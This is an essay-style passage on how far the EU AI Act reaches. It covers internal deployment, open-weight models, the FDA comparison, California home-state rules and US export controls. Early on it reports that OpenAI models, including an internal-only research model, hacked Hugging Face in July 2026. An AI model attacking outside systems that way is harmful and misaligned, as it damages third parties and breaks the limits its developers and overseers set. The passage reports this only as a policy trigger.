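If a developer keeps its best model to itself and sells Europeans a weaker one, the Act may still cover the better model. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the international law firm Bird & Bird, lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the EU market. They include using it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For instance, an unreleased model that runs part of a chatbot service sold in France might count as being on the market.

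The question became more urgent after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, and argues that companies can't assume the EU AI Act doesn't apply to models they keep in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

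It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways to read the Act as covering it. The memorandum also examines exceptions that point the other way, for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and for research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer whose model helps to design its successor could call this research, but the Commission could reply that the model also supports a commercial service. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind the court.

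Even on the broad reading, the Act covers only developers with some connection to Europe. A developer that sells nothing there and whose models don't affect Europeans' rights would probably be outside it. Enforcement would also be difficult, since the developer would have no European sales for the Commission to restrict. The argument therefore matters most for partial exit, where the developer still earns money in Europe and has to answer the AI Office's questions.

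Models with published weights create the opposite problem, because they can remain available after their developer leaves the market. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that the Act already covers foreign developers and open models that pose systemic risk. But people can copy weights from one website to another, as they could with DeepSeek's after Italy blocked its app. If a developer forbids Europeans to use its model but publishes the weights, law-abiding European companies lose the model while criminals can still download it.

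CEPS proposes making platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face responsible for the models they distribute. This could work for most businesses, which download models from well-known sites. It would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could get the same file through a file-sharing network. A safety rule has more effect on published weights if it applies before the first release, so the developer's home government usually has to impose it.

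### The FDA's hold over drug companies

A regulator can have great influence abroad when companies can't afford to leave its market, as American drug rules show. The foreword to Grabowski's 1976 book on drug regulation notes that the FDA's requirements affect foreign companies too, because the United States is such a large part of the world market. Since a company would rather run its expensive final trials only once, it has good reason to design them for the FDA and submit the same results to other regulators. This may explain Cockburn and colleagues' finding that FDA-approved drugs reached countries with better bureaucracies almost as quickly as other countries.

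Influence on this scale can also spread a rule's harm to other countries. The foreword attributes at least part of the worldwide fall in new drugs to the 1962 amendments, since a drug that is no longer worth developing for Americans may never reach anyone else. Despite the FDA's worldwide influence, American companies launched some of their discoveries in Britain and never at home.

The EU has less leverage over AI developers than the United States has over drug companies. Siegmann and Anderljung cite figures that put Europe at about 20% of the world's AI spending in 2021, and a Commission estimate of 22% for the EU. Both figures predate ChatGPT and cover far more than frontier models. An American developer that lost a fifth of its revenue would suffer but survive, while a drug company that left the United States would usually give up its largest market. Competition gives the EU more leverage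 than this comparison suggests, because a developer that left would lose its European customers to rivals.

Enforcement capacity is another weak point. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model even before its release. Doing so requires enough skilled staff, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. If developers doubt that the AI Office can check their work, they may stay in Europe but do less than the Act requires, which would also weaken the Act's effect abroad.

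Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament also doubt that Europe can shape AI when most leading developers are elsewhere. Bradford's theory partly addresses this objection, because the Brussels effect depends on where the customers are. The theory applies less to dangers that arise before a product has customers, such as an accident during training.

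### Rules where developers are based

American states where developers have their headquarters have a second source of influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. If one of them stopped selling to Californians, its offices, employees and records would still be there, and California's courts could still order it to produce documents or change how it operates. To escape a law that covers every company doing business in the state, the developer would also have to move out of California.

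A home-state rule can also affect people abroad even if the developer doesn't choose to keep a single version. If California requires better security during training, the model is safer from theft before the developer decides where to sell it, so Europeans benefit even if the developer withholds the model from them.

California has so far used this strong position to pass only a fairly weak law. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but on Herbosch's reading, the AI Act did. If California adopts the stricter duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have since requested, it could have more influence than the EU over how developers test models.

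The federal government has even stronger powers. In June 2026, its export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. CEPS concludes that the United States can end European access overnight without Europe having any say. It also reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The size of the European market had little to do with either event.

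The EU is also seeking an international agreement. Uuk reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep pursuing one despite American resistance, and that the EU supports an initiative led by Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety. Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will rely more on cooperation where market forces don't spread its rules far enough. The effort may therefore reflect doubts about the Brussels effect, though the EU could want a treaty anyway.

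### How to interpret an exit

Unless a developer is bargaining, its exit shows that compliance would cost it more than it expects to gain. The rule may still do society more good than harm, because a developer has little reason to count harm to people who aren't its customers. The case that a regulator has gone too far is stronger if several careful developers withhold valuable products while trying to comply. Nothing like that has happened under the AI Act. The two clear exits, of Meta's image models and Apple's Siri AI, mainly concerned data protection and competition law.

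A defender of the rule can reply that a few exits are acceptable if the rule changes what the remaining developers do everywhere. Suppose ten developers are the same size and 15% of their potential users are in the EU. If one leaves the EU market and the other nine add a safeguard worldwide, about 91% of all use has the safeguard. If all ten stay but add it only in the EU, the figure is 15%.

This defence holds only if the worldwide change is real and the rule caused it. The AI Act could plausibly change testing and security worldwide, since these are hard to split by region, but the leading developers had already begun that work. If the Act only wrote existing practice into law, even one important exit would be a large loss for little gain. The defence would be much stronger if a developer adopted a costly safeguard because the EU required it and then used it everywhere.

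Others think that control by the developer's home government matters more than either. The events of 2026 support this view for access to American models, since the June order removed a frontier model from the whole world and no European rule has done that. But stopping a model doesn't set a lasting safety standard. The order lasted 19 days, and the government never publicly explained what a model had to do to pass. The duties the EU imposes are public and apply to every developer, so they could influence routine testing more, even if Washington has more control over releases.

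If a country with a small market and no frontier developers wrote its own strict rule, the rule would have little influence abroad and a relatively high risk of causing exit. By accepting the documents that developers already prepare for the EU or California, the country could ask for much the same information with little extra work for them. It would have to rely on the EU or California to set a good standard, but developers would have little reason to stay away.
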